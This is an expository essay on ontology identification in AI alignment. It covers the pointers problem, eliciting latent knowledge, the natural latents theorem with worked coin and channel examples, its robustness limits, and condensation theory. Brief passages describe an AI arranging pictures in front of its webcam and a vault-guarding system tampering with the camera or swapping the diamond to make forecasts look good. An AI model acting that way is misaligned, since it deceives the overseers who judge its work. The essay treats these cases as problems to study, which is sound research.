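# Whether compressed latent structure can identify which concept a representation refers to

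## The problem of finding a human concept inside a machine's model

Ontology identification is the problem of working out which parts of an AI system's internal model of the world, if any, correspond to human concepts. An *ontology* here is the set of concepts an agent uses to model the world. Most people's ontologies include trees, money and other people, while a physics simulator's may include only fields and their values at points. To read a system's conclusions from its internal model, or to direct the system at a particular thing, people need to know where it represents the relevant concept, but training a system to predict well does not label the parts of its model.

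Some proposals start from compression. A mind much smaller than the world has to summarise it, and good summaries of the same world may well be similar. The hidden variables of two good predictors might then match closely enough to translate one set into the other. It is an open question whether such a match determines which thing in the world a given representation refers to.

*Latent*, or hidden, *variables* are quantities that a model includes to explain observations but that are not observed directly. *Observables* are the variables whose values both agents' models predict, such as the pixels of a camera image. Nearly everything people talk about is latent. The eyes detect light intensities, and the brain infers trees and rocks from them. Even a perfect reasoner could not deduce the position of every atom in a tree from a video of it, as the alignment researcher John Wentworth notes in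 *The Pointers Problem* (2020).

### Diamonds and strawberries

The standard example is a diamond. *Ontology identification problem*, an entry in the online reference work Arbital, considers how to design a program that turns as much of the universe as possible into diamond. The goal is precisely defined as the number of carbon atoms covalently bonded to four other carbon atoms, so problems with the design don't come from vagueness about what people want. Problems still arise because the programmers may not know what diamonds ultimately consist of, since protons turned out to contain quarks, which may themselves contain something else. Or the programmers may know exactly what diamonds are but have no idea how the program represents them.

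AIXI, an idealised agent with unlimited computing power, illustrates the problem. It weighs every computable hypothesis about the source of its sensory input. Each hypothesis is a program, and the best ones predict the bits from its webcam very accurately. We know what a program's output bits mean because they have to match the webcam's, but we don't know what its internal states mean. They may include an atom-by-atom model of the room, but there is no general rule for using the code to count the diamonds in that room. Asking the agent for pictures of diamonds doesn't help either, because it can arrange for pictures to be held in front of the webcam.

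Suppose instead that the programmers fix the representation in advance. They know only the physics of 1900, so they force every hypothesis to describe a universe of classical atoms, with carbon as object type 6, and they write the goal as the number of type-6 objects attached to four other type-6 objects. Because the real universe is quantum-mechanical, the simplest permitted hypothesis that fits the evidence is a universe of classical atoms containing an enormous computer, which simulates quantum physics and feeds the results to the webcam. The agent then tries to make diamonds in the imagined universe outside that computer. When human chemists learned about protons, they simply decided that a carbon atom had been a six-proton nucleus all along, but nobody has a formula for that step.

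Better physics doesn't obviously rescue the approach. *The optimizer won't just guess your intended semantics* imagines programmers who hold a quantum chemistry simulation fixed and let a search algorithm choose only the starting state, plus some rules for reading observations off it. They hope to look inside the state afterwards and spot the diamonds. But such a simulation can run any computation whatever. The search would probably settle on a starting state that contains a simulated computer, which predicts the data by some cheaper method, and the simulated atoms would be mere hardware. (This is a thought experiment. The search would need an absurd amount of computing power.)

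Arbital's *Goal-concept identification* uses a simpler example, in which someone asks a machine for a real strawberry, not a plastic one. It sets aside side effects, such as the machine mugging someone for their fruit, and philosophical doubts about what ought to count as a strawberry. People already have a good enough sense of what counts, but they lack a way to convey it to the machine.

The same problem arises when a machine has to report on a concept rather than pursue it. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a system that guards a diamond in a vault. A learned predictor forecasts what the vault's camera will show after each possible sequence of actions, and the system carries out the sequence whose forecast looks best to people. Some sequences swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera. A predictor that correctly forecasts the doctored footage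 must reflect the tampering somewhere in its computation, so the owner would like it to report whether the diamond is still in the vault.

The translation is easy to describe when the owner has one variable for the diamond's location, with values like "inside the vault" and "in a robber's pack", and the predictor has a variable for what is at each point in space. A short loop over the points converts the predictor's variables into the owner's. Christiano and colleagues worry most about predictors whose internal variables are neither finer nor coarser versions of human ones and may not look like abstractions at all.

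### The pointers problem

Wentworth states the problem in general terms by modelling a person as an agent that maximises expected utility, and observes that the inputs to the utility function are mostly latent variables in that person's own world model. People cared about friends and trees long before anyone had heard of quantum fields. They also care about how things are, not only how they seem. A person may want a missing friend to have lived happily, even if she never finds out, and may value the happiness of strangers she will never think about individually.

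A machine that is supposed to act on someone's values needs the inputs to those values, which are latent variables in that person's mental model. The *pointers problem* is to determine which functions of which variables, in the environment or in another agent's model, correspond to those latent variables, and what "correspond" means.

Sometimes nothing corresponds to a human concept. Someone can sincerely want ghosts to be happy, even though ghosts don't exist. *Cognitive Constructivism and the Epistemic Significance of Sharp Statistical Hypotheses in Natural Sciences* (2010) quotes a 1984 passage in which the statistician Brian Everitt makes a similar point. He says that researchers name a factor "verbal ability" and start to treat it as a real thing, when it is only a shorthand for correlations among test scores. Trees, by contrast, are a pattern that recurs all over the planet, and looking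 at one tree gives information about the next. An alien with a very different world model could learn this pattern too, because it helps with prediction.

A machine that adopts a person's world model also adopts its mistakes, but if the machine keeps its own better model, the variables on which the person's values depend may not be defined there. Asking people for ratings does not solve this problem. If an AI showed people snapshots of possible worlds and asked for a ranking, most people would fail to notice a genocide that never reached the news, and the AI could conclude that they prefer genocides to go unreported. Observing people's choices isn't enough either, because choices don't reveal how much people value the welfare of those their choices never affect.

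Wentworth's plan in *The Plan − 2025 Update* is to understand abstraction well enough to look through an AI's internal concepts for a good target, then aim the system's search at that target. One commenter replied that love and humour may depend on the architecture of human minds, and so may not be natural concepts for an AI, an objection that would hold even if "tree" translated perfectly.

Agreement about observables is not enough to translate a concept from one model to another. *Why Care About Natural Latents?* describes two agents, Alice and Bob, who give roughly the same odds on any bet they can formulate. Alice models a run of numbers as rolls of one biased die, while Bob models the same numbers with a big, complicated neural network. Alice's model contains a variable called the bias, but Bob's contains a great many activations, none of which is labeled as the bias.

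### Entropy and shared information

Comparing Alice's variable with Bob's calls for a measure of how far one settles the other. Take a fair coin and a cheap camera that logs each toss but gets one in ten wrong, equally often for heads and for tails. Call the toss *X* and the log entry *Y*. The *entropy* of *X* is the average number of bits it takes to state its value:

$$H(X) = -\sum_x p(x)\,\log_2 p(x)$$

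For a fair coin this comes to 1 bit. The *conditional entropy* $H(X\mid Y)$ is the average number of bits it still takes to state *X* for someone who already has *Y*. A reader of the log knows that each entry has a 0.9 chance of being right, which leaves

$$H(X\mid Y) = -0.9\log_2 0.9 - 0.1\log_2 0.1 \approx 0.469 \text{ bits.}$$

*Mutual information* is the difference, $I(X;Y) = H(X) - H(X\mid Y) \approx 0.531$ bits. It measures how much the log reduces uncertainty about the toss.

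A good predictor is a good compressor, because an efficient code uses $\log_2(1/p)$ bits for an event to which the coder gave probability *p*. Suppose someone wants to send the true tosses to a friend who already has the log. If she correctly expects nine entries in ten to be right, she uses about 0.15 bits for each correct entry and 3.3 bits for each wrong one, which averages 0.469 bits per toss, or 469 bits for a thousand tosses. If she treats the log as worthless, she needs 1,000 bits. If she trusts it too much and expects only one error in a hundred, she needs about 677.

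Writing down the model itself also takes bits, and latent variables can reduce the number needed. One compact description of trees in general, plus small corrections, takes fewer bits than a full record of every tree. A 2026 primer, *A Test Suite for Concepts*, treats generalisation and compression as the same achievement because a mind that has moved beyond memorising examples holds something compact that still predicts.

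If the camera were replaced with one that always writes "tails" for heads and "heads" for tails, both conditional entropies would drop to zero and the mutual information would rise to the full bit. The log would be perfect by every measure in this section, but anyone who took its words at face value would be wrong about every toss.

### What it takes to pin a concept down

Identifying a concept in a network can mean quite different things. Suppose an engineer finds a pattern of activity in the vault's predictor from which she can compute the diamond's position. She has recovered the information, but the pattern could be about the diamond or about the diamond's image on the camera. This is a question of *reference*, the relation between a representation and the thing or property in the world that it is about. The system may also select actions without using the pattern. That concerns the pattern's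 *causal role*, meaning its effect on the system's later computation and behaviour.

Recovering the information means finding a variable that determines the concept and is determined by it, whatever labels its values carry. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) reviews how neuroscience, computer science and philosophy use the word "representation". On the most permissive usage it finds, any internal state that depends statistically on a thing represents it, so a heart rate represents excitement. This usage doesn't distinguish between candidates that occur together. A cell in the visual cortex that responds to a bright patch beside a dark one carries information about an edge in the image, the boundary between two objects and surface texture, and the correlation doesn't identify which of these the cell represents. *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026)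 goes further, arguing that a system can have high mutual information with something in its environment even though none of its states functions as a representation of that thing.

A representation that refers to something can be mistaken about it. A person who puts on glasses that flip the image will at first reach left for an object on her right. Baker and colleagues point out that her visual system still carries as much information as it did before, like the miswired camera. We can call her perception mistaken only if there is a fact about what her internal state is supposed to refer to.

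Patterns among symbols have long seemed too weak to determine what the symbols refer to. In 1990 Stevan Harnad asked whether anyone could learn Chinese from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary alone, when every entry leads only to further entries. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) applies this puzzle to language models. It distinguishes five things that researchers call "grounding" and argues that only referential grounding, which connects a representation to something in the world, is relevant to the puzzle. It also argues that some models, particularly those fine-tuned on human feedback, have the right causal and historical relations to the world for their states to be about it. *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’* (Cojocariu, 2026) agrees that only referential grounding is relevant but maintains that the problem remains unsolved. If Coelho Mollo and Millière are right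 about these models, part of what fixes reference lies outside any pattern one could find in the model's variables.

Information can be present in a state without being easy to use. The signal leaving the retina, for example, already contains information about which object is in view, but later stages have to rework it before it can easily guide anything. Even a state that holds the right information in a convenient form could have no effect on behaviour. Jacqueline Harding's 2023 criterion, discussed in *Representation in large language models* (2025), therefore requires that the system use the information to perform its task. Testing for use takes an *intervention*, which sets a variable from outside instead of observing its value.

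Some would tie reference more closely to use. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) draws on a tradition in which an internal state gets its content from its causal role, which includes both its causes and its effects. On that view, enough facts about use would help fix reference, but facts about shared information alone would not.

### Two senses of "same structure"

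"Same structure" is also ambiguous. It can mean *informational equivalence*, where two variables each determine the other, exactly or nearly, under a given probability distribution. The coin and the miswired log are equivalent in this sense. Variables that are equivalent under one distribution may not be under another. For example, a thermometer's reading may determine a room's temperature on every day in the record, but stop doing so once someone warms the bulb by hand.

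"Same structure" can also mean the same place in a pattern of relations. The *relational structure* of a concept system is the pattern of similarities or other relations among its items, regardless of what the items are. For example, most people judge orange to be between red and yellow in similarity, so one could look for whatever occupies the matching position in a machine's colour space.

Neither kind of sameness implies the other. Two fair coins tossed in different cities have the same relational structure (two outcomes, equally likely, each excluding the other), but their mutual information is zero. Conversely, if each whole temperature from 1 to 100 degrees has its own random serial number, temperature and serial number determine each other perfectly, but the serial numbers of neighbouring temperatures are scattered across the whole range, so the pattern of distances is lost.

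The two also require different evidence. To establish informational equivalence, one needs to know how the variables behave jointly, either from records of both on the same occasions or from a theorem that constrains their joint behaviour. Two theories, natural latents and condensation, rely on theorems. Natural latents are latent variables that make the parts of the data independent of one another and that an observer can recover from different parts. Condensation is Sam Eisenstat's account of how to divide information among latent variables so that answering any set of questions requires retrieving little more information than necessary. Even where natural latents guarantee a translation in principle, *Natural Latents* (2025) leaves the agents to work out which words correspond to which latents. A relational comparison does not need shared occasions, because one can tabulate the similarities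 within each system separately and then look for a way to align the two tables.

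## Natural latents: when shared predictions guarantee a translation

If Alice's model and Bob's neural network predict a die's rolls equally well, must something in Bob's network correspond to the die's bias in Alice's model? One reason to doubt it, made famous by W. V. O. Quine, is that two theories can make exactly the same testable predictions and have entirely different internal structures. But babies learn new words from a handful of examples, which they could hardly do unless they already divided up the world in much the same way as the adults around them.

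*Natural Latents*, by Wentworth and David Lorell, answers the question about Bob with a theorem. Alice checks two conditions on her own latent. If both hold, Bob's latents contain the information in hers, as long as he makes the same predictions and his latents fully explain how the parts of the data are related.

### Mediation and redundancy

Alice's model $M^A$ is a probability distribution over the data and her latent $\Lambda^A$. Bob's model $M^B$ is a distribution over the same data and his own latent $\Lambda^B$. The data $X$ come in parts, $X_1$ and $X_2$, such as the first 500 rolls and the next 500, and both agents divide them in the same way. They also agree on the observables, in that they give every possible set of data the same probability:

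$$P[X=x\mid M^A]=P[X=x\mid M^B]\quad\text{for all }x.$$

They are free to disagree about anything outside $X$.

A latent *mediates* between the parts if the parts are independent given the latent:

$$P[X_1,X_2\mid\Lambda]=P[X_1\mid\Lambda]\;P[X_2\mid\Lambda].$$

The bias of a die, for example, mediates between its rolls. The first 500 rolls help predict the next 500 only for someone who doesn't know the bias. The theorem requires both agents' latents to mediate. This is a fairly natural requirement, since people usually put latents in a model to explain why parts of the data are related. Given the latent, those parts have to be independent in each agent's model, but not necessarily in the world.

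A latent is *redundant* if each part of the data is enough to work it out. That means there are functions $f_1$ and $f_2$ such that

$$\Lambda=f_1(X_1)=f_2(X_2),\qquad\text{or equivalently}\qquad H(\Lambda\mid X_1)=H(\Lambda\mid X_2)=0.$$

For example, any small patch in a photograph of a bicycle may be enough to tell the bicycle's colour.

A *natural latent* is both a mediator and redundant. The temperature of a gas in equilibrium is approximately one. Measuring any sizeable chunk of the gas gives a good estimate of the temperature. Given the temperature, the detailed state of one chunk provides almost no further information about a distant chunk.

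### Why the theorem holds

Suppose $\Lambda$ mediates between the parts and $\Lambda'$ is redundant over them. Then $\Lambda$ determines $\Lambda'$, so $H(\Lambda'\mid\Lambda)=0$.

To see why, suppose it were false. Then for some value of $\Lambda$, the other latent $\Lambda'$ could still be either *a* or *b*. With $\Lambda$ fixed, the two parts of the data vary independently, so $X_1$ could indicate *a* while $X_2$ indicates *b*. But redundancy means that the two parts always indicate the same value, so this can't happen. *Natural Latents* explains the same idea in terms of information flow, where any information that reaches both parts has to pass through the mediator.

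Bob's latent mediates, because we assumed that his model explains how the parts are related. If Alice's latent is natural, it is redundant, and it is therefore a function of Bob's, which is the translation result. Bob's latent may contain a lot of other information and need not be natural. If it is natural too, the same argument applies in reverse, so each latent determines the other.

A natural latent is therefore the smallest mediator, in the sense that it can be computed from any other mediator, and also the largest redundant variable. Wentworth and Lorell take this as a reason to expect many different systems to use natural latents. A system that predicts some observables from others through a narrow channel has reason to keep only the smallest mediator, and one that has to cope with unreliable inputs has reason to track information that several inputs share. They offer both arguments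 as intuitions, which the theorem doesn't prove.

Real latents meet the conditions only approximately. Write $I(X_1;X_2\mid\Lambda)$ for the mutual information that remains between the two parts once $\Lambda$ is known, and suppose it is at most $\epsilon_{\text{med}}$. Suppose also that $H(\Lambda'\mid X_1)\le\epsilon_1$ and $H(\Lambda'\mid X_2)\le\epsilon_2$. Then

$$H(\Lambda'\mid\Lambda)\;\le\;\epsilon_{\text{med}}+\epsilon_1+\epsilon_2.$$

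The paper proves this with diagrams, but for two parts a short calculation is enough. Start by splitting the uncertainty about $\Lambda'$ into what $X_1$ would remove and what would remain:

$$H(\Lambda'\mid\Lambda)=I(\Lambda';X_1\mid\Lambda)+H(\Lambda'\mid\Lambda,X_1).$$

The last term is at most $\epsilon_1$, since $X_1$ alone nearly determines $\Lambda'$. For the other term, $X_2$ also nearly determines $\Lambda'$, so $X_1$ can't be much more informative about $\Lambda'$ than it is about $X_2$:

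$$I(\Lambda';X_1\mid\Lambda)\le I(X_2;X_1\mid\Lambda)+H(\Lambda'\mid\Lambda,X_2)\le\epsilon_{\text{med}}+\epsilon_2.$$

The errors simply add, so small failures of the two conditions lead to a small failure of the conclusion.

### Why Alice can't do without either condition

Alice can't get the guarantee from a weaker condition, because she doesn't know which latent Bob uses. His latent could be as crude as $X_1$ itself, which mediates trivially because once someone knows $X_1$, they can learn nothing more from it about $X_2$. He could equally well use $X_2$. A guarantee that covers every permitted Bob has to cover both cases, so each part must determine Alice's latent by itself, which is the redundancy condition.

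The theorem assumes mediation. Without that assumption, the guarantee would be easy to meet but worthless, because a "latent" that always equals 7 is a function of anything Bob might have.

The conditions are necessary only for a guarantee that holds whoever Bob is. If Alice knew that Bob was another human, for example, her concept might translate even though one part of the data doesn't reveal it. The redundancy condition rules out many concepts. In Wentworth's example of the missing friend, no part of the person's data settles whether the friend lived happily, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that a machine's model contains that variable.

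### A coin flipped two thousand times

In the worked example from *Natural Latents*, Carol has a coin and thinks its bias, the chance of heads, is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. She flips it 1,000 times and notes the median, meaning the side that came up more often, then flips it another 1,000 times. Let $\Lambda$ be the bias and $\Lambda'$ the median of the first batch.

The flips are independent given the bias, so $\epsilon_{\text{med}}=0$. The first batch determines its own median, so $\epsilon_1=0$. The second batch usually has the same median as the first, but may not if the coin is nearly fair. Averaged over everything Carol might see, this gives $\epsilon_2\approx0.058$ bits.

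A rough estimate gives about the same number. A thousand flips locate the bias to within about $1/\sqrt{1000}$, or 0.03. The median is in serious doubt only if the bias lies within 0.03 of one half, and Carol assigns that a probability of about 0.06. In that range the median is close to a toss-up, which is one bit of uncertainty, so the average uncertainty is about 0.06 bits.

If we use the larger redundancy error for both batches, the theorem bounds the uncertainty about the median, given the bias, at $0+2\times0.058\approx0.12$ bits. Keeping the two redundancy errors separate, which the paper leaves as an exercise, lowers the bound to $0+0+0.058$ bits. The actual uncertainty, calculated directly, is only about 0.041 bits, because knowing the bias exactly is more informative than seeing another thousand flips.

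This translation goes only one way. Someone who knows the bias can nearly always name the median, but knowing the median reveals little about the bias. The median isn't a natural latent because it doesn't mediate between the two batches. They have about 3.9 bits of mutual information, and the median accounts for less than one bit.

How we group the data can make a large difference to the error. For 1,000 rolls of a die, any 999 give nearly the same estimate of the bias. But Wentworth and Lorell's error bound grows with the number of parts, so treating each roll as a part gives a poor result. They recommend grouping the rolls into two batches of 500.

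### How often natural latents exist

An exact natural latent exists only when some function of $X_1$ always equals some function of $X_2$, and $X_1$ and $X_2$ are independent given that shared value. Even a little noise can violate these conditions.

*Two Classical Answers to What Do Two Variables Share* (2026), a follow-up by another writer, connects the problem to older work in information theory. Suppose $X_2$ copies a fair bit $X_1$, except that one per cent of the time an independent coin toss replaces the copy. The mutual information falls only slightly, from 1 bit to 0.955. But any pair of values can now occur, so only a constant can be determined with certainty from each variable alone. The amount of information that can be determined this way, which Gács and Körner defined in 1973, drops from 1 bit to zero.

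The same problem arises with the fair coin and the camera that logs one toss in ten wrongly. If we take the toss as the latent, it mediates perfectly, but the log still leaves 0.469 bits of uncertainty about it. If we take an empty latent, it is perfectly redundant, but it accounts for none of the 0.531 bits of mutual information between the toss and the log. The simplest variable that accounts for the whole dependence carries 0.873 bits, by a measure that Wyner introduced in 1975, which is more than the mutual information. An exact natural latent exists only when the Gács–Körner figure, the mutual information and Wyner's figure are equal.

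More accurate measurements don't always reduce the redundancy error. Suppose $X_1$ and $X_2$ are two measurements of the same quantity with normally distributed errors. The follow-up measures redundancy error by how much one measurement adds to what the other reveals about the latent, which is more lenient than Wentworth and Lorell's measure. Even so, the redundancy error of the simplest exact mediator approaches half a bit per measurement as the two measurements become nearly identical. This happens because adding a second, equally good measurement always cuts the typical error in estimating the quantity by a factor of about 1.4, however accurate both are.

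An error of half a bit may not matter much when the two measurements share twenty bits, but it would matter a great deal for a yes-or-no concept, which carries at most one bit. So to judge whether an approximately natural concept is close enough, we have to compare the error with the amount of information the concept carries.

### Agents who almost agree

The error terms allow Alice's and Bob's latents to be slightly off, but the theorem still requires their predictions to match exactly. No two real agents make identical predictions, and a useful machine may well predict better than the people who consult it. Nearly identical predictions do not guarantee nearly equivalent natural latents. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* (2024), another post in the natural latents series, gives a counterexample.

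Let $X_1$ be a random million-bit message and $X_2$ the output of the channel that carries it. Alice is almost certain that the channel copies the message perfectly, while Bob is almost certain that the output is unrelated noise. Each assigns probability $1/2^{50}$ to the other's view.

For Alice, the message is very nearly a natural latent. It mediates exactly between the two ends of the channel and can almost always be read from either one. For Bob, the two ends are very nearly independent, so an empty latent is enough. Both latents have errors of roughly a billionth of a bit, yet Alice's contains a million bits about the message and Bob's contains none.

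The usual way to measure how far apart two sets of predictions are is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*,

$$D_{KL}(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_x P(x)\log_2\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}.$$

The KL divergence is the average number of extra bits someone needs to encode data from $P$ with a code that is ideal for $Q$. Here it is about 50 bits in either direction. If Alice is right about the channel, the best code for the data needs about a million bits, and Bob's code is only 0.005 per cent longer. Two agents can therefore compress the same data almost equally well while their natural latents have almost nothing in common. This weakens any argument that infers shared concepts from good compression alone.

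Readers of the post replied that Alice and Bob don't really agree. Fifty bits corresponds to odds of about a quadrillion to one, and the two are firmly convinced of opposite things about the channel. One reader doubted that two systems trained on slightly different data would differ in this way. Another suggested that a sensible agent would keep a separate set of latents, and a probability, for each of the two theories of the channel. These are good reasons to think the example is unusual, but they don't supply a measure of closeness under which the theorem would hold.

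The post discusses such a measure, but its authors are reluctant to give up Kullback–Leibler divergence because it fits so well with the rest of information theory. The post also discusses basing the theory on a single true distribution, which both agents would try to approximate.

The most developed repair is to require a particular natural latent, obtained by *resampling*. An agent draws a fresh value for each part of the data from that part's distribution given the other parts, and uses the fresh values as the latent. Alice usually gets a copy of the message, while Bob usually gets noise, with a tiny chance that it contains the message. The two latents still differ by about a million bits in how much they reveal about the data. But if both agents receive the same value of the latent, their conclusions about the data differ by only about 100 bits on average. An addition to *Natural Latents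 Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* proves a bound of this kind that covers other cases too, but describes it as mediocre because it gets worse as the number of variables grows.

### The Solomonoff version

Wentworth and Lorell prefer to avoid the problem by doing without probabilities. *A Solomonoff Inductor Walks Into a Bar* (2024) restates the theorem for Solomonoff inductors, idealised reasoners that look for the shortest programs that reproduce their data. In the story, one inductor in a foreign bar points at an unfamiliar drink and orders "one of those". The bartender, another Solomonoff inductor, brings a drink of the kind the customer expected. If the bartender had sorted drinks by alcohol content and the customer by colour, the customer might have pointed at a blue drink and received a pink one. The puzzle is how they arrived at the same categories from one example.

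Each drink is a string of bits, $x_i$. Write $K(a\mid b)$ for the length of the shortest program that outputs *a* when given *b*. The two conditions become statements about description length:

- For mediation, a shared string $\Lambda$ and one short string $\phi_i$ per drink together come within $\epsilon$ bits of the shortest description of this form for all the drinks.
- For redundancy, a shared string $\Lambda'$ and a string $\phi'_i$ come within $\epsilon'$ bits of the shortest description of drink *i* alone, for each *i*.

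It then follows that

$$K(\Lambda'\mid\Lambda)\le O\big(\epsilon+\epsilon'+\log K(x)\big),$$

where $K(x)$ is the length of the shortest program for the whole data set. The reasoning is much like before. To describe all the drinks briefly, one must write down anything that two drinks have in common only once, so it has to go in $\Lambda$. To describe each drink briefly by itself, one can't put anything in $\Lambda'$ that is irrelevant to that drink. Since the same $\Lambda'$ has to serve for every drink, it contains only what they all share. So $\Lambda$ contains everything in $\Lambda'$.

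When there are several kinds of drink, the customer and the bartender each try to sort them into groups. Each group must have its own natural latent, and different groups must share no information. Any two drinks that share information must therefore go in the same group, so there is at most one such sorting. If it exists, the customer and the bartender find the same groups, and a short program can convert either person's latent for a group into the other's.

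This version has no predictive distributions, so Alice and Bob's disagreement over the channel has no obvious counterpart in it. *Interoperable High Level Structures* (2024), a later set of research notes, describes the switch to this version as the best way so far to close the loophole. But the reasoners in the bar still have exactly the same strings, which already divide the scene into individual drinks. The post calls this its "most egregious simplification". They also share background knowledge and a computer, although the error terms can cover the extra program length needed to simulate one computer on another. No program can compute $K$ in general. A reviewer pointed out that the post also lacks a rigorous example of such a latent, and suggested a construction that would probably produce one.

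The bound is also uninformative for small concepts. Its logarithmic term is negligible beside the information in a rich category like a kind of drink, but larger than a concept of only a bit or two. Whether the diamond is in the vault is a single bit, which a very short program can specify whatever Bob's latent contains, so the bound holds even if his latent has no information about the diamond.

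### Who divides the data into parts?

The earlier *Minimal Motivation of Natural Latents* (2024) gives both agents the same spreadsheet and treats each column as a part of the data. But the world isn't already divided into parts, and the choice of parts affects which latents exist.

Suppose someone tosses two fair coins, writes both results in a notebook, and copies them onto a second page, making four entries. If the parts are the two pages, the natural latent is the pair of results, which contains two bits. If the parts are the two coins, each with its original entry and its copy, the parts are independent and the natural latent is empty. If each of the four entries is a part, no natural latent exists, because some entries share information but nothing is common to all four. Condensation, a more general theory, allows for information that only some parts share. Alice and Bob could agree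 on the probability of every possible notebook and still find different latents if they divided it into parts differently.

*Interoperable High Level Structures* calls the choice of variables one of the theory's "big degrees of freedom" and considers two ways to make it. Each variable could be a whole object. Someone who studies one or two mai tais closely can learn the general chemical composition of mai tais, and different mai tais are roughly independent once that is known. A natural latent across objects therefore looks like the meaning of a noun. The variables could also be features of one object, such as small regions of a car's body, any of which shows the car's colour. This kind of latent looks more like what an adjective describes. For a tree, the first approach gives what trees have in common, while the second gives that tree's genome, which someone could sequence from almost any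 piece of it.

Adjectives raise another difficulty, which *A Robust Natural Latent Over A Mixed Distribution Is Natural* (2024) illustrates with a red marker and a red car. Redness may be a natural latent over the parts of each, but that doesn't explain what makes it the same property in both. One approach is to imagine an object that is the marker with some probability and the car otherwise. If a latent over its parts remains natural as that probability changes, it is also natural for the marker and for the car. Both objects then have a colour drawn from the same set of values, and "red" names one of those values. This works only if we can already match the parts of a marker to the parts of a car.

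This leaves open which parts to use. The notes don't settle whether to look for the category "apple" after accounting for redness, or for redness after accounting for "apple". They also suggest that some features, such as colour, depend on human senses, so an AI with different sensors may divide an object differently. For large physical things the choice may not be hard, since separate regions of space and stretches of time are obvious candidates. The choice is harder for a concept like money, because it isn't clear what would count as a piece of the data that reveals the concept by itself.

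### What Alice learns about Bob's model

If all the premises hold, Alice can translate a value of Bob's latent into a value of her own. She has Bob's model generate data from his value, then infers her latent from those data in the usual way. If the premises hold exactly, she gets the same result every time she repeats this for a given value of Bob's latent. To do this, she needs to know which of Bob's variables form his mediator and how to run his model from them.

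Alice doesn't need Bob to have anything resembling her concept, though. Suppose Bob's latent is the first 500 rolls, stored in order. The theorem still applies, because one can estimate the die's bias from those rolls. But it would be odd to say that Bob has a concept of bias, since Alice has to extract it from the rolls herself. Her method also relies entirely on the data, so it can't distinguish two concepts that always agree there, even if they differ elsewhere.

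If Bob's latent is natural too, the match is closer, but it still holds only up to an invertible relabelling. Bob's variable could be the bias with every value replaced by an arbitrary code number, like the log of the camera that swapped heads and tails. *Why Care About Natural Latents?*, which argues for the theory, claims only that it establishes approximate isomorphism "in at least some cases". The premises also leave open what Bob does with his latents. He might bet on the bias every day, or his network might contain the variable but never use it when he acts.

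## Condensation: dividing shared information into separate concepts

A natural latent contains only information that every part of the data reveals, but many concepts apply to only some of what an agent observes. Condensation, a theory Sam Eisenstat published in 2025, sorts information by which parts of the data share it. For example, the notebook that records each of two coin tosses twice has no natural latent over its four entries, but it has a condensation with one latent for each coin, attached to the two entries that record that coin's toss.

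Eisenstat proves that agents who sort the same information efficiently end up with corresponding systems of latents. But the correspondence holds between groups of latents, and a single latent may share no information with its counterpart in the other system.

### Why the shortest code can be unreadable

Suppose someone records each day's weather as sunny, cloudy or rainy. If half the days are sunny, a quarter are cloudy and a quarter are rainy, she can write 0 for sun, 10 for cloud and 11 for rain. No code is shorter on average, and this one encodes each day separately.

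If the three kinds are equally common, the same code averages 1.67 digits a day, slightly more than the entropy of $\log_2 3\approx1.585$ bits. She could save most of the difference by numbering every possible 100-day record and writing down only the number of the actual one, which takes 159 digits instead of about 167. But then nobody could find out whether it rained on day 37 without decoding the whole number.

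Demski (2025), in *Condensation*, an introduction to Eisenstat's theory, points out that classical information theory judges compressed descriptions only by their length. The shortest program for a body of data might resemble an elegant scientific theory, but it could equally well be incomprehensible. So even if two minds compress the world very well, their compressed models may not divide into parts that anyone could compare.

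Eisenstat's theory therefore uses an objective that counts how much stored information one has to retrieve to answer a question, instead of the total length of the store. Demski explains this with the example of an information desk. Guests bring questions from a known list, and the clerks keep the answers in notebooks, each tagged with one or more questions. A guest asks all their questions at once, and a clerk fetches every notebook tagged with any of them. The objective counts all the text in those notebooks.

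Fluid mechanics and population dynamics, for example, both use differential equations. If each subject's notebook explained them separately, the clerk would have to carry the same explanation twice for a guest who asked about both subjects. A separate notebook on differential equations, tagged with both subjects, avoids the duplication. If it were also tagged with French history, the clerk would carry it needlessly for guests who asked only about French history. The best arrangement therefore puts shared information in separate notebooks, each tagged with exactly the questions it helps to answer.

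Demski finds this retrieval rule artificial. "What are the capitals of France and Germany?" could count as one question, and a sensible clerk might consult a general guide before deciding which other notebooks to fetch. But if the clerk could follow the guide to any notebook, storing a separate compressed answer for every possible request would minimize how much the clerk retrieves, and no notebooks would be shared. Counting storage as well as retrieval might restore the reason to share, but that would be a different theory, and Eisenstat's theorems depend on the original rule.

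The desk example also sets no limit on how long the clerks can take to follow their instructions. A real mind has limited computing power and may keep a concept in a wasteful form because it's quick to use. Condensation doesn't predict this, which weakens the case for applying its results to brains or trained networks.

### The conditioned score

In the probabilistic version, the questions become *given variables* $X_1,\dots,X_n$, which the latents must explain. These could be observations, but Demski prefers to think of them as questions of interest, because dividing observations into variables already assumes some concepts. They could also be concepts an agent already has. The latents may contain information that isn't a function of the given variables, so a new concept need not be definable in terms of old ones.

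Each notebook becomes a latent $Y_S$, where $S$ is the set of given variables it contributes to. There is one latent for each set, though many of these latents may be empty. The latents that contribute to $X_i$ must together determine $X_i$. For repeated flips of a biased coin, the bias contributes to every flip, and each flip also has its own latent for the part of the outcome that the bias doesn't determine.

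Say that $Y_T$ is *above* $Y_S$ if $T$ contains everything in $S$ and more. A clerk who fetches $Y_S$ always fetches the latents above it too, and can use them to decode it. The *conditioned score* for a set of questions $Q$ is therefore

$$\chi(Q)=\sum_{S\cap Q\neq\varnothing}H(Y_S\mid Y_{\supsetneq S}),$$

where $Y_{\supsetneq S}$ means all the latents above $Y_S$. A stricter *simple score* uses $H(Y_S)$ for each latent, as if every notebook had to make sense by itself.

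The conditioned score can't be lower than $H(X_Q)$, the joint entropy of the answers. Harwood (2026), in *Condensation*, a close reading of the paper's definitions, relates this quantity to code length. A code in which no codeword begins another must use at least $H(X_Q)$ binary digits on average. The fetched latents determine the answers, so the latents' joint entropy is also at least $H(X_Q)$. If the latents are listed from the most widely shared to the least, their joint entropy is the sum of each one's entropy given all the earlier ones. The score conditions each latent only on those above it, so the score is at least as large as this sum.

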